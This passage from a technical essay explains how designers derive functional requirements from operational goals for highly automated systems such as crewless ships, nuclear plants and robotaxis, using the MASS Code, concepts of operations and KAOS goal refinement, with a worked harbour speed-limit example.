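# Deriving functional requirements from operational goals in highly automated systems, and the role of the operator

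## Goals, functions, requirements and the operator

A functional requirement is a testable statement of what a system, or one part of it, must do. In a highly automated system such as a crewless ship, a nuclear power plant or an airliner, some requirements apply to software and machinery, and others apply to people. Designers derive them by starting from the purpose of the whole system and working down until every task has someone or something responsible for it and a test of whether it gets done. The operator is the person who performs, monitors or intervenes in the system's functions, on board or remotely.

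On a conventional ship, much of this is never written down. A captain who slows down on entering harbour looks at the traffic, judges the distance to the quay, decides on a speed and orders it. Nobody has to specify how these steps connect until software takes over some of them.

### Operational goals and functional goals

Operational goals are the purposes of the whole system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives two for a nuclear plant in *Nuclear power plants* (2018), its control-room design standard IEC 60964: generating electricity in a controlled way and limiting the release of radioactivity. For a ship, the operational goals are its mission and the phases and operations within it. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (2024) follows one line of a cargo ship's goals from top to bottom. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues at DNV, a company that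 certifies ships against technical rules, wrote the method for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA).

| Level | Example | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Safe and timely transport of cargo from port X to port Y | Operational |
| Mission phase | Arrival in port | Operational |
| Operation | Perform docking | Operational |
| Control function | Perform manoeuvring | Functional |
| Control action | Adjust speed | Functional |

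The mission, phase and operation describe what the ship is doing and where, while the control function and control action describe what has to work for the ship to do it. The IEC defines a function as a purpose that one can state without mentioning the physical means of achieving it. A functional goal is the performance that the function must reach. For example, "perform manoeuvring" does not specify whether the ship uses a rudder, swivelling thrusters or a tug, or whether a person or a computer steers, so designers can settle the functions first and decide what to automate afterwards.

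The split between the two kinds of goal comes from the nuclear industry. EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), a review of nuclear, aviation, defence and maritime practice for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), traces it to IEC 60964 and a companion standard, IEC 61839. Under IEC 61839, *Nuclear power plants* (2000), designers first define the plant's fundamental objectives. They then break the top-level functions into a hierarchy, down to the control functions that they will assign to humans or machines. Next they work out what information each function needs, and finally they add time requirements based on normal, abnormal and accident conditions.

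The distinction between goals and functions is partly one of convenience. EMSA's reviewers note that systems engineers use the two terms interchangeably. The upper levels read better as operations and the lower levels as functions. Separating them is still useful because one function often serves several operations. For example, a ship must maintain its stability both while loading cargo and while its crew fights a flood. When the reviewers tried to put everything in a single tree, the same functions kept recurring and the tree grew too large to use, so they drew two linked structures instead.

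A designer moves down the hierarchy by asking how something is done. For example, a ship docks partly by manoeuvring. To check the result, the designer moves back up and asks why. No firm rule sets the number of levels, and EMSA's reviewers found no document that offered one. The important decision is where to stop. Kvinnesland and colleagues stop when a single agent is responsible for each control action. An agent is a person or piece of software that performs or supervises such actions. If two agents still seem to share an action, the analyst divides it further. If that becomes too detailed, the analyst names the agent that makes the decision.

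A control action is one step of a function, and it belongs to one of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, or acting. EMSA's reviewers took these stages from a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. For a ship slowing down, the stages would be reading its speed and position, comparing them with the speed limit and the distance to the quay, choosing how much to slow, and changing the thrust. In practice, the stages depend on one another and often loop, and automating one changes the human work in the others.

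The word "task" causes confusion because standards have defined it differently. IEC 60964 used to define tasks as actions by either humans or machines, while IEC 61839 kept the word for human actions. The 2018 edition of IEC 60964 adopted the narrower meaning, in which people perform tasks and what systems perform are called functions.

### From a goal to a requirement

A goal becomes a requirement when it can be tested and someone has to meet it. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition*, part of its systems engineering handbook, distinguishes functional requirements, which define what functions the system must perform, from performance requirements, which define how well it must perform them. Its example is a controller that steers a rocket by swivelling its engine. The initial statement, that the controller "shall provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes", is too general to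 test. Engineers therefore turn it into several statements with numbers, which require the controller to swivel the engine by at most 9 degrees (within a tenth of a degree), at no more than 5 degrees per second, and with a force of 40,000 pounds.

Deriving requirements from goals takes more than rewording them. *System Requirements Definition* (Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan) describes every requirement as an engineering decision and notes that one need may produce several requirements. For example, if the need is "the ship must not enter harbour too fast", a designer has to decide what counts as too fast, where the harbour begins, which instrument measures the speed, and how soon the ship must slow down if it exceeds the limit. Each of these decisions produces a separate requirement, and any of them could be wrong.

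Performance requirements also apply to people. The IEC defines them as quantitative requirements on tasks, and since 2018 it has defined tasks as things that only humans do. A design can therefore specify how quickly an operator must notice a fault, just as it specifies how quickly a thruster must respond, but specifying a time does not ensure that the operator can meet it.

### Performing, supporting, monitoring and intervening

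An operator can be involved in a function in several ways, and each calls for different requirements. The agent that performs a control action is responsible for its outcome. An agent that supports the action does part of the work or supplies something the performer needs. In one of EMSA's examples, a navigation system calculates the ship's arrival time, and a remote operator supports it by loading the traffic rules of the destination port.

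Supervision combines monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means checking that the system is running and that the function is going as intended. Intervening means stepping in when it is not, because the system has malfunctioned or outside conditions have exceeded what its designers allowed for. To monitor, the operator needs information and attention. To intervene, the operator also needs working controls, the authority to use them and enough time. A requirement that the operator "shall supervise" the approach to the quay is too general to specify any of these needs.

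Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish active supervision, in which a person continuously watches the automation and may step in at any moment, from passive supervision, in which a person is available and steps in when the system requests it. Active supervision suits situations that leave little time to respond, because the operator already knows what is going on. Under passive supervision, the operator often has to work out what led to the alarm before acting. Software can also supervise, but no agent may supervise itself. Many guidelines reduce these differences to a single scale of levels of automation, which hides some of them.

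### Why the operator still matters

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that a system does not depend less on its operator just because the operator does less by hand. Designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator, yet they still leave the operator some tasks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that the more advanced a control system is, the more the operator's contribution matters. A supervisor without skill would not know what to look for and could not take over effectively if needed.

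In *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, Knee and Schryver (1989) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory observed that designers often automate whatever is economical to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Because physical work is usually easier to automate, the operator is left mostly with diagnosis and decisions, which makes the job harder even though the operator looks less busy. Automating the physical work may also remove the cues it used to supply about the state of the process.

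They cite an experiment in which technicians diagnosed faults in electromechanical equipment with the help of an expert system, an early, rule-based form of artificial intelligence. When the technicians only supplied data and followed directions, they and the software together performed worse. Situations kept arising that the software's designers had not anticipated, and the technicians were too passive to compensate. A 1980s expert system is a poor guide to how often modern navigation software will fail, but the division of labour is familiar, with the machine handling what its designers foresaw and the person handling the rest.

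Knee and Schryver accept full automation as a workable aim for relatively simple processes. For complex ones, they conclude that engineers must design the operator's role as deliberately as any other part of the system, even if the operator is there only in case the automation fails. There is still a serious case for removing the operator altogether, as they cite an estimate that human error played some part in 70 to 90% of major accidents in the aircraft, process and power industries. However, that estimate leaves out the accidents that operators prevented, so it does not show whether a system would be safer without people.

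One classification of operator roles compares how much responsibility a person has with how much control. A pure supervisor has full responsibility but no direct control, which can be uncomfortable. A person in this role also needs help to stay alert and to keep an accurate picture of what the system is doing.

### Three ways to derive requirements

Systems engineering starts from what the customer and other interested parties expect and a description of how they will use the system. Engineers turn these expectations into "shall" statements, break them down and assign them to parts of the design, so that each requirement traces back to a need. Space agencies, aircraft manufacturers, defence departments and nuclear designers all work this way. For a control room, the IEC recommends a team that includes specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) and plant operation,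 as well as systems and instrumentation engineers. Engineers may still consider the operator's role late in the process. NASA lists the division of functions between people and machines under "other inputs that might be useful" for defining requirements, not under typical inputs, although it adds that the roles must be clear wherever operators are critical.

Interface design starts from the people who will use the system and the work they have to do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers it in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a standard for the human-centred design of computer-based systems, which it confirmed as current in 2025. The main activities set out in an earlier standard, ISO (1999), were to understand the context of use, specify what users and their organisation require, produce a design, and evaluate it. One of that standard's principles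 was a suitable division of functions between users and technology. The approach produces user requirements and an interface that designers have tested against them. Its practitioners are mainly human factors and usability specialists and their project managers. For control centres, including those from which someone might supervise a ship, ISO (2000) provides a separate design process, from clarifying the purpose to collecting feedback from operation.

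Risk-based safety starts from what can go wrong. An analyst takes a control action such as "adjust speed" and asks what would happen if the system failed to provide it, provided it too late, or provided too much of it. In Kvinnesland and colleagues' example, a ship that fails to reduce speed close to the quay would, at worst, hit the dock at transit speed. The analyst then looks for mitigations, which stop the unsafe condition from becoming an accident, and records who or what must detect the problem and respond. These mitigations become requirements. Safety engineers and classification societies such as DNV use this approach, and civil aviation uses its own version to decide which functions need closer study.

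The approaches overlap. A risk analyst needs a list of functions before asking how they might fail, and an interface designer needs to know which functions the operator performs. The approaches differ mostly in where they start, so someone using one can easily miss a requirement that would be obvious with another.

### A ship enters harbour

The cargo ship bound for port Y illustrates the difference. It has no crew and is in the arrival phase, manoeuvring through the harbour towards its berth. Inside the harbour it must stay below 5 knots (about 9 km/h). One operator supervises it from a remote operations centre ashore.

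In Kvinnesland and colleagues' breakdown, a propulsion and motion control system performs the control action "adjust speed". It drives the ship's azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push in any direction. It takes commands from an autonomous navigation system or, if necessary, from fallback systems, and depends on the ship's power supply. The remote operations centre has a backup system with a joystick.

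The obvious requirement is that the navigation system shall keep the ship below 5 knots in harbour. Suppose the ship is doing 7 knots and is not slowing down. The navigation system might correct the error, or it might be causing it. An independent system might raise an alarm, in which case the operator must understand it, decide what to do and take the joystick while there is still room to stop. The ship might instead automatically hold its position, a fallback state it enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. Or the speed sensor might be wrong, so that every screen ashore shows 4 knots, which is within the limit.

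A designer can write requirements for each of these cases. But IEC 61839 acknowledges that functional analysis covers only the events and combinations of failures that designers anticipate. The operating staff must diagnose and handle unforeseen situations, which are outside the standard's scope. For the ship, the operating staff is one person ashore with a set of screens and a joystick. What must the software do, what must the operator do, and how would anyone know that the list is complete?

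## Writing down how the system will be used, and its limits

To judge whether a list of requirements is complete, designers need something to compare it with. The concept of operations (ConOps) describes who will use the system, how, where and under what limits, so designers can check the list against it, and engineers draw requirements from it.

### What a concept of operations contains

The engineering society IEEE (1998) set out the format in its guide IEEE 1362. A document in this format describes the system from the user's viewpoint and in the user's vocabulary. It starts with the existing system, justifies the changes, and then describes the proposed system under nearly the same headings. For the crewless cargo ship, the existing system is a ship with a crew. Describing it first helps identify things that a crew does without instructions, such as moving out of other ships' way when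 something breaks.

The main part of the document is a set of scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how the system interacts with people and its surroundings. IEEE recommends several versions of each scenario, including normal operation, heavy load, exceptions and degraded operation. NASA's *Concept of Operations Annotated Outline* similarly calls for "off-nominal" scenarios, which cover failures, poor performance, unexpected environmental conditions and operator errors. These are meant to reveal capabilities or safeguards that the normal scenarios would not. NASA also recommends labeling each scenario, for example as DRM-0100, so engineers can trace requirements back to it.

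Ideally, representatives of the users write the document. IEEE notes that the buyer, a consultant or the developer may write it instead, but users should then review and approve it. Users do not have to supply numbers. They can ask for a "highly reliable" system and explain why they need one, and the buyer or developer must then turn this into a testable requirement. For a crewless ship, finding the users can be difficult because the company may not yet have hired the remote operators.

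Many complex systems never had a written operational concept. Hugo and Farris (2015), in *Towards An Operational Concept for Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, note that the nuclear industry did not write them for existing US plants, so designers of new reactors had little to work from besides operating procedures. Their version answers six questions (what, who, when, where, why and how), and the "how" includes an initial division between automatic and manual control.

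There is less evidence that writing a ConOps leads to a better system. Hane Hagström and Bergsjö (2025), in *Using Concept of Operations to Design Human-Centric Manufacturing Systems for Novel Products*, used the method to plan a battery assembly plant, with six workshops and 166 participants overall. They found that it brought human needs into a design process that often treats people as an afterthought. But the project was still running, so they could not fully evaluate how well the method worked.

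### From a scenario to a "shall" statement

To derive a requirement from a scenario, a designer asks at each step who depends on the outcome and what they need. An engineer then decides which agent must meet that need, how well, and how to test whether it does. The table shows this process for two scenarios from the harbour example, with illustrative labels and numbers.

| Scenario | Stakeholder need | Requirement |
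|---|---|---|
| HARB-0100 (normal): the ship approaches the harbour at 8 knots, slows down and continues to its berth | The harbour master needs ships to enter slowly enough to stop for other traffic | The navigation system shall reduce the ship's speed below 5 knots before the ship crosses the harbour limit |
| HARB-0200 (degraded): one of two speed sensors fails inside the harbour, and the operator takes over with the joystick | The operator needs to know that automatic speed control is no longer reliable, and which sensor still works | The navigation system shall detect the failure within 2 seconds; the remote operations centre shall sound an alarm and identify the working sensor within 3 seconds of the failure |
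| HARB-0200, continued | The harbour master needs someone or something to control the ship's speed at all times | The operator shall take control within 30 seconds of the alarm; if the operator does not, the ship shall enter a fallback state |

The normal scenario produces one requirement and the degraded scenario produces four, including one for a person. The last requirement is still too general because it does not specify what the fallback state is or where the ship should enter it.

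### How the limits nest

The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (the MASS Code) makes the ConOps the base document for approving these ships. The code is non-mandatory, and the organization invited governments to put it into effect on 1 July 2026. The code separates the limits of the whole ship from the limits of each system on it.

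The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and cannot do safely. It covers the geographical area, traffic, weather, communications coverage, modes of operation, and the division of tasks between people and machines. An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which one system or function works as intended. These conditions can be external, such as wind speed, or internal, such as the failure of a component. The envelope includes the ODDs of all the relevant systems.

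Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that the standard definition of an operational envelope covers operation under human control, unlike the car industry's definition of an ODD. The operator's abilities are therefore part of the ship's limits.

In the degraded harbour scenario, for example, suppose that automatic speed control needs two working sensors to stay within its ODD. When one sensor fails, the function leaves its ODD, and the system should be able to detect this. The ship as a whole is still within its envelope, because the envelope allows the operator to control the speed by joystick. Under the MASS Code, the ship is now in a degraded state, and it may continue to its berth.

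If the link to shore also fails, nobody can control the speed in a way the envelope allows, so the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding its position. If the thrusters then lack the power to hold it against the wind, the ship has gone beyond its fallback state, and the company should activate a contingency plan, such as sending a tug. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

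The code sets conditions on fallback states. Designers should define in advance how the ship enters and recovers from each one, and should be able to test both. Being in a fallback state should not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

The code's terminology is not fully consistent. Its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for continuing at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. A ConOps should make clear which state the term refers to, because an operator needs to know whether the ship will carry on or wait.

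Designers choose how wide to make the envelope. With a wider envelope that relies on the operator to cover for failed systems, the ship enters a fallback state less often and operations are interrupted less, but the operator has to perform well in more situations.

### What the document must specify about people

For each phase of the voyage, the International Maritime Organization expects the ConOps to identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which agent performs each one, which agent supervises it, and where those agents are. It should also describe the conditions for switching between modes. For the control action "adjust speed", an illustrative version might look like this:

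| Phase | Who adjusts speed | Who supervises | If the link to shore fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Navigation system | Operator, passively | The ship continues on its route for up to an hour (degraded state) |
| Arrival in harbour | Navigation system | Operator, actively | The ship moves to a waiting area and holds its position (fallback state) |
| Docking | Operator, by joystick | Collision-warning software | The ship moves clear of the quay and holds its position (fallback state) |

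Losing contact with the ship is tolerable at sea but much more serious beside a quay, so a single statement such as "the ship shall stop if it loses contact" would be wrong for at least one phase of the voyage.

The document should also state the minimum number of people needed and their tasks. Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it in all modes and has the means to intervene. Under the code, remote operators responsible for managing a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions. This is a demanding assumption if one operator supervises several ships. A separate summary of how tasks are allocated in normal, abnormal and emergency situations should therefore make it possible to evaluate the operators' workload.

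The link or the remote operations centre may also become unavailable. If a security incident cuts communication, the ship should enter a fallback state and be able to stay there until someone restores a secure link. If an intruder compromises the centre, the company should be able to isolate it, and another centre or someone on the ship may take control. The ConOps should describe the backup centres and the conditions for transferring control.

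Designers also need to plan for an operator who does not respond while the link still works. Software on the ship cannot easily distinguish an operator who has collapsed from one who is busy with another ship. The 30-second limit in the harbour scenario covers both cases, because the ship enters its fallback state whatever the cause.

### When stopping is the wrong response

The simplest fallback state for a vehicle is to stop, but driverless taxis in San Francisco have shown several times why this is not always good enough.

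Around midnight on 28 June 2022, a driver near Golden Gate Park pulled up behind two cars operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, that did not move when the light turned green, according to Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Over a 90-minute period, nearly 60 Cruise vehicles across the city stopped working after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages seen by Wired and described in SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets* (2022). That September, a robotaxi stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee came to move it.

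Stopping serves the most obvious safety goal, because a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, but it conflicts with the goal of keeping the road open for everyone else. Human drivers usually pursue this second goal without being told to, so designers can easily leave it unwritten, and then they have no reason to reject stopping as a fallback. Thieme and colleagues suggest that driving to a parking space first might have been less disruptive. They also observe that the cars were within their ODD. Designers therefore have to specify how a vehicle should behave in the conditions in which it may operate, as well as list those conditions.

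NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into an estimated 242 Cruise vehicles that might brake too hard or become immobilised within their ODD (*ODI Resume*, 2022). When it closed the case, it found that the risk depends heavily on where a vehicle stops and how easily others can detect it, according to GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024). A requirement to stop should therefore specify a suitable place.

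A larger case followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said the cars wait deliberately, to avoid entering an intersection inappropriately. At around 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, the answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were.

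Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nine minutes after the mayor texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. Waymo emphasised that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This figure does not measure the effect on other people, because it includes any car that blocks a fire truck for three minutes and then drives away.

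Waiting for confirmation was reasonable for one car but did not work for hundreds at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to fix if a company treats each vehicle as independent. The heavy-load scenario that IEEE recommended in 1998 is meant to expose this kind of problem.

More than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu stopped in Wuhan, China, one evening in spring 2026 because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries. The fallback depended on staff as well as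 software, and there were apparently too few staff for so many cars.

### Scenarios that nobody writes down

If the writers of a ConOps overlook a scenario, they will not derive requirements from it. The Star reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no script for (*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). On 4 July 2026, for example, some ran out of battery power in holiday gridlock, according to *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026).

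One response is to write a longer catalogue of scenarios. This helps most if the writers vary the scale and duration of a problem as well as its type. Waymo had thought of dark traffic lights, and maintained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. For the cargo ship, the writers could similarly ask what happens if five ships lose contact with the same centre and all try to hold their position in one harbour. Even a longer catalogue will have gaps. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

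Data from operation can fill some of the gaps, but only after something has gone wrong. After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars ask for help less often. Before a storm in November 2026, it reduced its fleet, and it paused its service that morning. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Field data also accumulates slowly for ships, because a company with two crewless ships will encounter far fewer surprises in a year than one with thousands of cars.

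Under the MASS Code, companies should re-evaluate the ConOps after changes to the hardware, software, operation or management of the ship or its remote operations centre. For example, if a centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the original assumptions may need another review. A similar rule might have helped Waymo, whose confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars. But someone has to notice the change, which is easier when a second ship arrives than when a fleet grows by a few cars a week.

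A well-chosen fallback state offers some protection even against failures that nobody foresaw. The ship can hold its position when it has no reliable speed data, whatever the reason. This works only if the software detects that something is wrong and the ship is somewhere it can safely wait. If a faulty sensor shows a safe speed, the software may not detect the fault, and the ship then depends on the operator ashore to notice it.

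## Systems engineering: from goals to assigned requirements

If a faulty sensor shows 4 knots while the ship is doing 7, the navigation software can meet all of its requirements and the ship will still break the harbour speed limit. The requirements depend on an unstated assumption that the sensor is right. Systems engineers try to catch such gaps by working down from the goal in steps small enough to check. Functional decomposition gives them a list of functions and the agents that perform them. Goal-oriented requirements engineering also requires a proof that the items on the list are together sufficient to achieve the goal.

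### Breaking a mission into functions

An analyst divides the mission into phases, starting a new one wherever the ship's surroundings change recognisably. EMSA's reviewers produced a generic starting set of 26 top-level functions, ranging from navigation to responding to medical incidents. They made emergency response a separate mission phase, although it is unplanned, so that analysts would also examine how automation copes with fires, flooding and lost communication links. A matrix of operations against functions then shows which functions each operation relies on. Docking, for example, relies on ballasting, watertight integrity and security, which someone thinking mainly about steering could overlook.

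Most of the maritime, nuclear, aviation and defence documents in the review support using goal hierarchies, both to divide work between people and machines and to assess risk. But they define the levels differently. A 1991 NASA report splits a flight into periods, phases and segments, while IEC 61839 moves from abstract functions to the functions of a type of system and then to those of individual equipment. None of the documents gives prescriptive rules for defining the levels, so two competent teams could produce different hierarchies for the same ship.

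The level at which a function is analysed can change the result. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that a function analysed at a high level takes on the risk level of its most critical part. They limit this variation by dividing functions until each control action has one agent. For example, to keep the ship to its speed limit, the navigation system gives commands and the propulsion and motion control system carries them out. The analyst therefore splits the function there and analyses each part separately, assuming that the other works.

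A more basic limitation, which EMSA's reviewers acknowledge, is that function trees do not show how functions depend on one another. For example, propulsion acts on navigation decisions, and many other functions need communication. The reviewers listed monitoring and control as a separate function, even though it is part of the others, because losing it in a power cut at the remote operations centre could be critical. A tree also provides no way to test whether the functions under a goal are enough to achieve it.

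### Goals as logical statements

The KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") method includes such a test. The idea behind the test dates to 1987, when the computer scientist Yue argued that requirements are complete if they are sufficient to establish the goal they refine. Van Lamsweerde, who helped develop KAOS, recounts this history in *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00* (2000).

In KAOS, engineers break a goal down in two ways. An AND-refinement replaces a goal with a set of subgoals that together are sufficient to achieve it. An OR-refinement lists alternative sets, any one of which would be sufficient. For example, "the ship moves safely to its berth" might have one set of subgoals in which the navigation system steers, another in which the operator steers from shore, and a third in which a tug moves the ship. Each alternative describes a different system, with more or less automation.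 Engineers also record conflicts, where achieving one goal may prevent another.

To make refinements checkable, engineers can write goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A goal then defines which histories of the whole system are acceptable. Most goals follow one of four patterns: achieve a condition, cease it, maintain it or avoid it. The harbour speed limit is a goal to maintain:

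InHarbour ⇒ Speed < 5

The double arrow means that in every state from now on, if the ship is in the harbour, its speed is below 5 knots. A goal to achieve something usually needs a deadline:

Alarm ⇒ ◊≤30s OperatorInControl

The diamond means "at some time in the future", here within 30 seconds. A third symbol, ○, means "in the next state". Writing a goal this way forces the designer to make some decisions. For example, under the first formula, a gust that pushes the ship to 5.1 knots for one second violates the goal, and the designer has to decide whether that is the intention.

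Goals such as "safe and timely transport" cannot be written this way because they have no sharp boundary between success and failure. For these goals, engineers use a looser, qualitative method that records whether each subgoal helps or hinders the main goal.

### Which agent can be responsible

Like Kvinnesland and colleagues, engineers using KAOS stop refining when one agent can take responsibility for each goal. They also check whether the agent is capable of achieving it. *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) describes an agent by the variables it can monitor and those it can control. An agent can realise a goal if some behaviour based only on these variables produces exactly the histories that the goal allows. Navigation software with no speed reading could obey the speed limit by never moving the ship, but this would not realise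 the goal because it is far more restrictive than the goal requires.

They proved that an agent cannot realise a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. The harbour examples below are illustrative.

| Condition | Example from the harbour |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot monitor a variable in the goal | The navigation system must respond to the ship's true speed, but receives only sensor readings |
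| The agent cannot control a variable that the goal constrains | Collision-warning software must keep the ship below 5 knots, but has no connection to the thrusters |
| The goal depends on the future | The ship must slow down before a crossing of the harbour limit that has not happened yet |
| Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | The ship must hold its position in any wind, including wind that is too strong for its thrusters |
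| The goal has no deadline | The operator must take control "eventually", so no delay ever counts as a failure |

When an agent cannot realise a goal, the designer refines it further. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the example of an autopilot that should enable reverse thrust once an aircraft is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot monitor this directly, so the engineers assume that the aircraft is moving there exactly when its wheels are turning, and make a wheel sensor responsible for sending pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The autopilot then only has to enable reverse thrust when it receives pulses, which it can do. But Letier and van Lamsweerde point out that the assumption about the wheels is too strong, because the wheels may not turn when an aircraft aquaplanes on a wet runway.

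KAOS also allows only one agent to control each variable, so on the cargo ship, the navigation system and the operator's joystick cannot both control the thrust. The designer has to define two separate commands and a selector that chooses between them. The selector needs its own requirements, such as who may switch it and when.

### From the speed limit to an operation

The earlier requirement to slow below 5 knots before crossing the harbour limit fails two of the five tests, because it refers to the future and to a true speed that the navigation system cannot monitor.

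To remove the reference to the future, the designer needs a condition that the software can check now. Suppose the ship approaches at 8 knots (4.12 metres per second) and its thrusters can slow it by 0.02 metres per second every second. The distance that it needs to slow to 5 knots (2.57 metres per second) is

(4.12² − 2.57²) / (2 × 0.02) ≈ 260 metres

The designer can therefore define a slow zone that includes the harbour and begins 600 metres outside it, which leaves a generous margin. The original goal then has the following subgoals, with illustrative numbers:

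| Subgoal | Responsible agent | Type of goal |
|---|---|---|
| The ship enters the slow zone at 8 knots or less | Navigation system | Requirement |
| While the ship is in the slow zone and its measured speed is 4.5 knots or more, the slow-down command is on in the next state | Navigation system | Requirement |
| The measured speed is within 0.3 knots of the true speed | Speed sensors | Expectation |
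| The measured position is within 50 metres of the true position | Position sensor | Expectation |
| While the slow-down command is on, the ship loses at least 0.02 metres per second every second | Propulsion and motion control system | Expectation |

Together, these subgoals are sufficient. Any true speed of 4.8 knots or more gives a reading of at least 4.5, so the command stays on until the ship is below 4.8 knots. The remaining 0.2 knots allow for a short delay in the thrusters' response.

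KAOS uses "requirement" more narrowly than most engineers do. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) defines a requirement as a goal assigned to a single agent in the new software, and an expectation as a goal assigned to a single agent in its environment, which may be a person, a device or other software. The new software cannot enforce expectations, but the proof depends on them as much as on the requirements.

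The next step is to turn the navigation system's second requirement into operations that programmers can implement. In *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* (2002), Letier and van Lamsweerde distinguish what an operation does from when the software may or must perform it. The domain precondition and postcondition describe the change itself, such as a command going from off to on. Three kinds of required condition then tie the operation to a goal:

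- A required precondition is a permission: the software may perform the operation only if the condition is true.
- A required trigger condition is an obligation: the software must perform the operation as soon as the condition is true, provided the domain precondition also holds.
- A required postcondition is something extra that must be true after the operation.

The slow-down requirement has the form C ⇒ ○T, where C is "in the slow zone with a measured speed of 4.5 knots or more" and T is "the slow-down command is on". Letier and van Lamsweerde provide a ready-made pattern for goals of this form, called Immediate Achieve. It produces two operations:

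| | Start slowing | Stop slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain precondition | The command is off | The command is on |
| Domain postcondition | The command is on | The command is off |
| Required condition | Trigger: the software must start when C is true | Precondition: the software may stop only when C is false |

To see that these conditions guarantee the goal, suppose C is true. If the command is off, the trigger condition requires the software to turn it on. If the command is already on, the software must not turn it off. Either way, the command is on in the next state.

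A designer working by intuition would probably write the first operation and forget the condition on the second. Letier and van Lamsweerde observe that first drafts tend to be incomplete in this way, and that comparing them with a pattern reveals what is missing. The omission may do no harm while no part of the software cancels slow-downs, but it could if someone later adds a function that cancels them to keep the ship on schedule. To guard against this, they treat every change as possible unless a condition forbids it. A proof that holds under this rule still holds when someone adds another operation.

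New goals can still conflict with old ones. Suppose a collision-avoidance goal requires the ship to speed up to get out of a ferry's way, but the speed limit does not allow it to stop slowing down. The software must then perform an operation that it is also forbidden to perform. KAOS has a consistency rule for detecting such cases. The remedy is to decide which goal should take priority, because rewording the operations would only hide the conflict.

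### What the designer expects of the operator

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the example of a nuclear plant's safety injection system, which responds to a loss of coolant, to show how a goal comes to be assigned to an operator. The software cannot observe a loss of coolant directly, so the engineers use low water pressure as a sign of it. The first version of the goal is that the injection signal is on if and only if the water pressure is below a set point called "Low".

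Another goal is to avoid injection during normal start-up and cool-down. The two goals conflict only if the pressure falls below "Low" during one of these phases, so the engineers add an exception for both phases.

The software cannot apply this exception by itself because it cannot monitor which phase the plant is in. One solution is to give the operator two buttons. The operator must push "block" when, and only when, the plant enters normal start-up or cool-down, and "reset" when it leaves. The software overrides safety injection after a block and enables it again after a reset. The software's task is a requirement, while the operator's task, which is now safety-critical, is an expectation.

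Under the earlier rule for a failed speed sensor on the cargo ship, the operator takes control within 30 seconds of the alarm or the ship enters a fallback state. In KAOS, this rule becomes two goals. The first is an expectation of the operator: Alarm ⇒ ◊≤30s OperatorInControl. It passes all five tests, since the operator can hear the alarm and move the joystick, and the goal has a deadline. The second is a requirement on the ship's software, which is needed because the operator might not take control in time.

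### Looking for ways the expectation can fail

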